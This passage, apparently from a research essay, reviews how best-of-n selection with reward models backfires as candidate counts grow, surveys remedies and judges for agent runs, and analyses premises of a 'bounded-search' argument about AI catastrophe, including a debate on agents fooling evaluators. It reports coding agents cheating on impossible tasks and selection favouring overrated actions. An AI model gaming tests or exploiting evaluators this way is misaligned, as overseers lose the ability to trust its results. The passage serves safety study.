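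Most of the wrong programs that scored highly were polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include documentation. Gui and colleagues caution that these correlations don't show what the reward models were responding to.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus, the top four programs were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models also changed from helpful to harmful depending on which model wrote the programs. The number of candidates a reward model can safely choose from therefore depends on the model that wrote them, and a test on one model's answers may not carry over to another's.

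### Which measurements predict failure

Gui and colleagues then asked which warning signs a developer could have used to decide whether to limit n. They split the prompts for each pair in half, measured the signs on one half, and checked on the other whether a limit helped. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, for 130 tests in total. A limit clearly helped in nine of them.

Each sign's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random case where a limit helped above a random case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The accuracy of the top four, compared with the average, scored 0.983. The spread of the scores in the tail, which needs no labels, scored 0.355. This is worse than chance, although the uncertainty interval of 0.133 to 0.589 includes 0.5.

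Ordinary rank accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the right answer outscores the wrong one, scored 0.972. Its difference from the tail measure was too small to distinguish from noise. In this collection, the reward models with bad tails were also bad at ranking in general, although in theory a reward model can rank typical answers well and fail only at the very top. The ranking of the signs is uncertain because there were only nine positive cases, all on a few reward models.

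Failures also occur outside programming, as the OpenAssistant result on school mathematics showed. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, Gui and colleagues found that a change of format can cause a failure. Four newer reward models showed no clear decline in accuracy on mathematics when they were given both the question and the answer. But when one of them, Tulu 3 8B, was given only the answer, formatted as though a user had written it, accuracy on MATH problems peaked at four candidates and fell by 6 points by 256. There was no clear decline when the test kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a placeholder. The format therefore seems to have mattered more than the missing question.

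### What a pool of answers can't show

Measurements on a pool of N answers per prompt can't show what happens in searches over more than N. With 32 candidates, even if the top-scoring one in 1,000 answers are all worthless, accuracy falls by at most 3 points, hardly more than the sampling error of about 2 points in a test with 500 prompts. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool, and their 59 reassuring results apply only to searches over up to 32 answers.

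The pool of 10,000 answers reaches much further into the tail, but results near its full size depend on very few answers. A random draw of 8,192 from the 10,000 includes the highest-scoring answer 82% of the time, so the measured accuracy for any one problem at that size mostly reflects whether that answer is right. These per-problem figures are unreliable, though their average over thousands of problems is dependable.

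Measurements are also limited because open-ended tasks such as conversation often have no true value to compare with a score, only people's preferences between pairs of answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the size of a reward model's error then isn't very meaningful, since rescaling the scores changes the error without changing any choice. They propose measuring how often the reward model disagrees with the true preference between two typical answers. They prove that best of n achieves the optimal win rate under true preferences if this disagreement is small and the number of candidates is well chosen. Too many candidates can still do harm, because agreement on typical answers doesn't guarantee agreement among the highest-scoring ones.

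### Budget caps and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues set a cap only if the top four answers were less accurate than average on one half of the prompts, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six failing pairs of reward model and task, and by 0.85 points over all 65 pairs. Drawing an answer at random, with higher-ranked answers more likely, raised accuracy by 9.2 and 0.68 points. The cap was only slightly better overall, but it also shows which pairs need attention. It requires labelled answers.

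The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues, which fits two normal distributions to the scores, needs no labels. In their tests, it never stopped before 32 candidates. These are the results for two of the reward models when the planned search was 8,192 candidates:

| | Skywork Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all problems, no stopping | 39.5% | 34.3% |
| Accuracy on all problems, early stopping | 39.4% | 35.0% |
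| Accuracy where selection backfired, no stopping | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy where selection backfired, early stopping | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Candidates saved | 28% | 32% |

The early-stopping rule cut the work by more than a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy, but it gave only partial protection when selection backfired. In those cases, best of 32 had been right 16% of the time with the Skywork model and 19% with the other before accuracy declined further. The rule prevented about a third of that further decline with Skywork and less than half with the other model.

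The rule treats the distribution with the higher average as that of the right answers, which was wrong for 11% of problems. This usually did no harm, because the rule then did not call for stopping. Stopping would have been a mistake in the 1.4% of cases where wrong answers had the higher average but right answers had the wider spread. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the averages would reduce this to 0.4%, while still covering most of the cases where stopping should help.

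### Adjusting the selection to each prompt

Hsu and colleagues use a version of the Hill estimator to decide how strongly to select. Their scores run from 0 to 1, so they apply the estimator to the distance from the maximum:

κ̂ = (1/K) Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ log((1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍i₎)),

where r₍i₎ is the i-th highest score and K is about the square root of the number of candidates. A large κ̂ means that many answers crowd near the top score.

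Their method, Best-of-Tails, converts κ̂ into a number α between 1 and 2. The formula is α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ̂. It then draws an answer with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where r is the answer's score and λ controls the overall strength of selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the top answers. At α = 2, it is only linear in the score. If λ is 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 is about 150 times as likely to win as one with a score of 0.5 in the exponential case, but only 1.8 times as likely in the linear case.

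Estimates of κ varied widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, so Hsu and colleagues argue that no fixed strength of selection suits every prompt. If their model of the tail is right, sampling noise can't easily explain the variation, because each estimate uses 32 tail answers and has a standard error of about 18%. With 50 answers per prompt, the estimate uses only 7 tail answers and the standard error rises to 38%. They warn that estimates from fewer than 50 answers are noisy. Scores that form several clusters can also distort the estimate.

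Tests of Best-of-Tails covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general requests, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates n grew, the true value from ordinary best of n typically rose and then fell, while a rule with fixed linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true values than the linear rule and avoided the decline. However, it adjusts the selection without any labels. Score spread performed poorly in tests by Gui and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt that scores alone can reliably identify dangerous prompts. They could not compare the methods directly because their data lacked the normalized scores that Best-of-Tails requires.

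### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues take information from inside the reward model instead. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The prediction is usually good for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. They call this *caution*. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates:

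| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The network trained only on GSM8K problems, but it also helped on the harder math problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning puzzles in BigBench-Hard. Predicting the reward model's own activations was important. A version that instead predicted a random network's output reached at most 74.9% on GSM8K with 512 candidates.

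In the last row, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better on two of the three tests and almost as well on the third. The gains may therefore reflect a weak reward model as much as the benefit of caution. Choosing familiar answers would work less well on tasks where the best answer is unusual.

Sriraman and Block propose a remedy that penalizes any probability that selection gives an output beyond M times its base probability. Ordinary best of n never makes an output more than n times as likely, so it incurs no penalty if n is at most M. They prove that with a suitable M, the remedy's win rate is still optimal and doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows.

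### Agents and robots

More recent work measures selection among whole runs of an agent, usually with few candidates. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a 2026 report on two open models, the model that did the task also judged the runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it compared five runs in a tournament. Selection improved accuracy on all six benchmarks. On part of BrowseComp, which tests web research, selection achieved about 70% of the improvement a perfect judge could have gained from three runs.

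A dedicated judge can be small. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained one with 4 billion parameters to find mistakes in agents' work. When this judge chose among several runs, the chosen runs succeeded 90.2% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same runs, the figures were 84.3% and 75.8%. Single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% and 75.6% of the time.

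Judges still miss much of the possible gain from selection. *FunDM* (2026) tested judges on 100 coding tasks, each with both passing and failing runs from an agent. Picking a run at random would solve 54.9 tasks on average, and a perfect judge would solve all 100. The best judge solved 74, choosing a failing run in the other 26.

Whether accuracy keeps rising with n depends on the judge. *AgentV-RL* (2026) compared judges on MATH-500 problems with 32, 64 and 128 candidates. Accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.0% when Qwen2.5 7B judged the answers by reasoning in text, and rose from 73.8% to 79.0% with a trained judge that worked as an agent. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working as an agent.

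These results support selection among a handful of runs, but they are success rates, so we can learn little about the tail from them. The tail studies used open reward models and mostly older or smaller language models. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on the reward models that the leading companies use in training, because those models are not public.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a scorer that predicts the safety and success of each candidate action. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions that the scorer overrated. With 75 candidates, drawing an action at random with a preference for high scores helped only modestly, and how strong that preference should be depended on the type of error and on whether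 the aim was safety or success.

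## What must be true for the bounded-search objection to hold?

A small number of candidates doesn't by itself make a system safe to use. In its strongest form, the bounded-search objection has six premises:

1. Harmful options are rare. A single draw from the base distribution is harmful with some small probability p.
2. For each decision, the system examines n options, and n is far smaller than 1/p.
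3. The search does not concentrate on harmful options, so each option it examines is harmful with probability p or less.
4. Training does not raise p.
5. If a harmful option does turn up, it does not win on score.
6. The system makes few enough decisions for the total risk to stay low.

Some of these are claims about scale, meaning how large one number is compared with another. Others are about independence or tails, and different evidence would refute each of them:

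| Premise | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rarity | Scale | Harmful options in ordinary samples |
| 2. Few options | Scale | A count of everything the system considers that comes close to 1/p |
| 3. No concentration | Independence of later options from earlier scores | More harmful options late in a search than at its start |
| 4. No rise in training | Independence of the model's outputs from the scores used in training | More harmful options after training than before |
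| 5. Harmful options lose | Tails, and independence of error from quality | Harmful options among the top scorers |
| 6. Few decisions | Scale | A number of decisions close to 1/(np) or above it |

### A single decision

The first four premises are enough for the objection to hold for a single decision. They imply that the chance of a harmful choice is at most np, which is small by premise 2. This bound holds for any tail and any relationship between error and quality.

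Premises 1, 3 and 4 together limit the average chance that an option the finished system examines is harmful. If p was one in a billion before training and n is 1,000, the risk per decision is at most one in a million. If training makes harmful options 100 times as common, and a guided search makes them another 100 times as common, the limit rises to 1%. Developers can estimate the average chance by inspecting all the options a system considers, since checking only its final choices would miss harmful options it rejected.

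The probability p has to cover every kind of harm. If there are a thousand kinds, each with a one-in-a-billion chance and no overlap, p is one in a million. If plans become dangerous when they move more than a certain amount of money, p also depends on the tail of the amounts in the base distribution. The bound requires no assumption about the tail of the scores, but estimating p may still require one about the tail of the options.

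Premise 2 is harder to check than it appears from published candidate counts. A coding agent that submits five patches may have considered and dropped many approaches while writing each one. If it weighs 20 alternatives at each of 50 steps, it has examined 1,000 alternatives before finishing one patch. Because each step builds on the winner of the previous one, the search is also directed and can reach much further than 1,000 independent samples. The number of finished patches therefore provides little evidence about premise 3.

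Premise 3 can hold for some directed searches, since the scores may lead towards harmless options. Premise 4 can likewise hold after some training, because training may make harmful options rarer.

### When harmful options are within reach

Premise 5 matters when n is close to 1/p or larger. Suppose p is 1% and a search covers 1,000 options, of which about ten are harmful. If the score is unrelated to harm, the top-scoring option is harmful 1% of the time, however many options the search covers. If harmful options always outscore the rest, the top-scoring option is almost certain to be harmful.

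Between these extremes, the result depends on the tails. Suppose harmless options have standard normal scores, and harmful ones score one point lower on average. If both groups' scores have the same spread, about one search in 4,000 selects a harmful option. If the harmful options' scores have a standard deviation of 2, about one search in six does. With p at one in a billion, the chance of selecting a harmful option would be at most one in a million in all these cases.

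A developer with labelled examples can test part of premise 5. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If errors are independent of quality, very high scores remain good evidence of quality when the curve keeps getting steeper, but eventually stop being good evidence when it flattens out.

They also prove that the winner's average true value, as a function of n, has no more turning points than average true value as a function of rank. So if average true value rises with rank and then falls near the top, a search that has started to get worse will never recover as n grows. The developer can stop at the first decline, provided the measurements are precise enough to distinguish it from noise. But even if no decline has appeared so far, premise 5 may still fail in a larger search.

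### Ten million decisions a day

A risk that is negligible for one decision may become significant over all the decisions a product makes. Take p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 1,000 again, so each decision has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful choice. A system that makes ten million decisions a day examines ten billion options, of which ten are harmful on average. The first four premises are therefore consistent with an average of up to ten harmful selections a day.

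The system reaches that limit only if harmful options almost always win. If the score is unrelated to harm, one winner in a billion is harmful, or one every hundred days. Premise 5 can therefore greatly change the total even when the first four premises hold.

Suppose the developers want less than a 1% chance of any harmful selection in a year, without relying on premise 5. The system examines about 3.7 trillion options a year, so p must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. To show this with 95% confidence by plain sampling, testers would have to examine about 10¹⁵ options and find no harmful ones. The system would take about 300 years to examine that many.

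Jones and colleagues define the *aggregate risk* of a set of queries as the chance that at least one of them produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers each once. If query i does so with probability pᵢ, and the answers are independent, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where n is now the number of queries. When the probabilities are small, their sum determines the result almost entirely. The aggregate risk can therefore be high even if no single query is dangerous. For a system that selects among several options, pᵢ becomes the chance that decision i ends in a harmful choice.

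The average chance can also be one in a billion when a few queries are very dangerous. Suppose one query in a million has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful option on each draw, and the others have none. The average is still 10⁻⁹, and ten of the dangerous queries arrive each day. For each of these queries, a search over 1,000 options has a 63% chance of including a harmful one, so premise 2 fails for them. Cutting n to 10 would reduce the chance to 1%. Developers who could identify these queries would need to limit the search only for them.

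The expected number of harmful selections doesn't depend on whether decisions are independent. But copies of the same model share faults, so a change in what users ask might cause a hundred failures in one day after months without any. A period without failures is therefore weak evidence that the total risk is low.

A company could probably tolerate ten harmful selections a day if they were bad patches that reviewers catch, but not if they were disasters. Repetition is less of a problem if only a few decisions could do serious damage. With the same p and n, 10,000 such decisions would have a total risk of at most 1%. However, a system that plans for a whole company may propose drastic actions much more often than one that answers routine questions, so the same p may not apply to both.

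### Would a more capable agent search more widely?

Yudkowsky, who expects extreme choices, denies that premises 2 and 3 will stay true. He argues that advanced agents search larger spaces of options than people do, so designers who try to imagine every strategy that fits a goal are likely to miss the one the agent finds.

Yudkowsky also argues that a limit at the final step may not be enough. An agent might accept any plan that is good enough, but one of the processes that suggest plans might be maximizing something else. Yudkowsky's example is a process that minimizes its own use of disk space. The final step would then examine only a few options, but earlier selection would have made them extreme. Premise 3 would fail, and counting the plans at the final step would not reveal it.

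A larger search space does not by itself refute the objection. If an agent gains access to a billion new options but considers only ten, the bound still depends on how likely those ten are to be harmful. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that the way a capable agent generates options makes harmful ones likely.

### Turner's two kinds of agent

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed that claim in 2022. Turner agrees that searching all possible plans for the one rated highest would be disastrous, because some plans would get their ratings by fooling the evaluator. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence. But Turner denies that capable agents have to choose plans through such a search.

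Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about getting a high evaluation from her, or about hard work itself. At first, both children study. As they become more intelligent, the first child looks for flaws in the mother's judgement. If the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, for example, the child might get a higher rating by spending time near the teacher. The second child has no reason to look for such flaws, because exploiting them would not involve any more hard work.

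Turner expects capable agents to resemble the second child. They can think about their own thinking, so they can predict that some lines of thought would lead them to misjudge a plan. For instance, an agent that values diamonds would avoid imagining an entity designed to persuade it that a worthless plan produces diamonds, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds. It may still make mistakes by accident.

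Turner also says that people consider few plans, and reports considering at most three in most planning sessions. Most of the selection happens when habits and learned expectations determine which plans come to mind. This observation resembles the bounded-search objection, but Turner's main argument concerns how an agent decides what to consider, and it doesn't require the number of options to be small.

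If Turner is right about this, an agent might examine a million plans, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of fooling its evaluation, and have at most a 0.1% chance of choosing such a plan. The first child might examine only three, but if each has a 50% chance of being an exploit, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. Turner explicitly distinguishes agents by whether a high evaluation is their goal. Someone who chooses the most enjoyable of five plans for the day is not like the first child, and neither is someone who searches widely to get something done.

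This argument supports premise 3. If it is right, harmful options could be rarer in a search than in the base distribution. But the argument is about an agent's motivation, and Turner describes in detail how such an agent might think without testing one. Zhong and colleagues found coding agents that cheated on most of the impossible tasks they were given, which shows that current systems often produce solutions that fool a test. Those agents may have learned to care about passing tests, so the result doesn't refute Turner, but it does show that developers can't assume the agents they train will avoid fooling an evaluation.

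### The replies to Turner

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent any safer, because the plans presumably aren't random. Safety depends on how the agent generated them. Shah thinks an agent that considered only plans similar to ones people had already tried would be safer for a while, but that people will eventually want novel plans. A system whose plans haven't been strongly selected probably isn't very capable.

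Shah also argues that Turner's approach moves the problem into training. Suppose a developer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards an AI system for the plan that produced them. The system may then come to value pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them competently without fooling itself. The harmful plans are now the ones it most wants to carry out, so training has raised the p in the premises.

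Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. One person may prefer pink diamonds and another white ones, but both would make diamonds if they became far more intelligent. Shah accepted that many small differences are harmless but said that larger errors, such as valuing the pictures, are dangerous. They therefore disagree mainly about how often training produces these larger errors, and neither offered a measurement.

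Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, objected that the conflict Turner wants to remove is still there. If an AI system's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the system may find what it considers an ingenious way to make diamonds and the programmer considers an exploit. The system will avoid only what looks like a mistake by its own standards. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that never improve and that have to judge an enormous range of plans. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed the definition to agents whose main or only aim is a high evaluation.

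Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, used people as a counterexample. People choose roughly the way Turner describes, but they still fall for scams and join cults, and some harmful ideologies come from sincere attempts to answer hard questions. Dai thinks dangerous ideas are common enough that even a limited search can find them. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then encounter dangerous ideas as often. Turner agreed that this was evidence of a higher density of dangerous ideas.

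Dai's argument combines premises 1 and 6. Suppose one idea in a million is dangerous and each person considers 10,000 ideas. Each person then has about a 1% chance of meeting a dangerous idea, so in a society of a million people, about 10,000 will meet one. Societies survive this partly because most people reject the ideas that a few adopt. A single system that acted on its own conclusions wouldn't have that protection unless its designers built in something similar.

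Dai also suggested that competition would favour systems that come closer to full maximization. Turner thinks the opposite, because a system that considers every plan must also work to defend its evaluation against the deceptive ones. This is plausible for a search of all plans, which no real system can carry out. It is less clear that the extra work would stop developers from gradually enlarging limited searches.

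One commenter compared two ways to find a picture that a face-recognition program rates highly. Searching all possible images would find meaningless patterns that exploit the program. But if a model trained on photographs of faces generated 10,000 images, the commenter expected the five highest-scoring ones to be faces. Another participant partly agreed, but pointed out that if the model produces an exploit once in a million images, a search over 10,000 is fairly safe, while one over ten million is not. The protection therefore depends on both the image generator and the size of the search.

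### How strong is the pressure towards maximization?

Even if current systems satisfy the premises, later ones might not. Companies may make searches wider, and training may produce agents that pursue their goals more single-mindedly. Grace accepts that such pressures exist but argues that they must be strong enough to bring systems close enough to maximization to cause a disaster within the period in question. How strong the pressures are and how close a system must get to cause a disaster are empirical questions, and showing that the pressures exist doesn't settle them.

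One pressure is economic, since a system that can pursue a goal by itself saves its user the work of planning. But Grace notes that users also have a reason to avoid extreme maximizers. If small errors in a goal lead such a system to very bad outcomes, users should also notice smaller unwanted effects and prefer something more predictable. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that users will still choose systems that are more agentic than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

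This check works only if smaller failures appear before large ones and users can recognize the smaller ones. A cheat that passes every visible test may look like good work to users. In Yudkowsky's account, the early failures are mild and seem easy to patch, so developers who fix them may wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem.

According to *coherence arguments*, an agent with inconsistent preferences can do better by making them consistent, so it may change itself in that direction. This is another possible pressure toward maximization, but Grace replies that such changes need not lead there. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace isn't sure how common such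 failed repairs would be.

Some useful systems may not be under such pressure. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules of the form "in this situation, do this". It could tidy a house reliably without searching for new ways to do it. Goals that concern only the near future also reduce the incentive to gather resources. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game shouldn't spend time acquiring money to invest in better chess.

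In 2022, Grace sketched a world in which the pressures turn out to be weak and most customers want systems that transform inputs in a known way, such as text or image generators. Developers have since built and sold many agents that pursue goals over many steps, including the coding agents discussed earlier, so demand has moved further towards agents than in that sketch. But an agent can still be far from a maximizer, and a growing market for agents doesn't show how widely each one searches.

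Grace also doubts that small errors in learned values would be disastrous. A face drawn without a nose looks wrong, but image generators trained on photographs rarely make that kind of error. A system trained on many examples of human values might likewise learn something close enough. However, the generated faces are ordinary samples, and nobody had searched for the image that scores highest as a face. They are good evidence that bizarre outputs can be rare, which supports premise 1, but much weaker evidence for premise 5, because a model may have learned to produce normal faces without being able to score strange images correctly.
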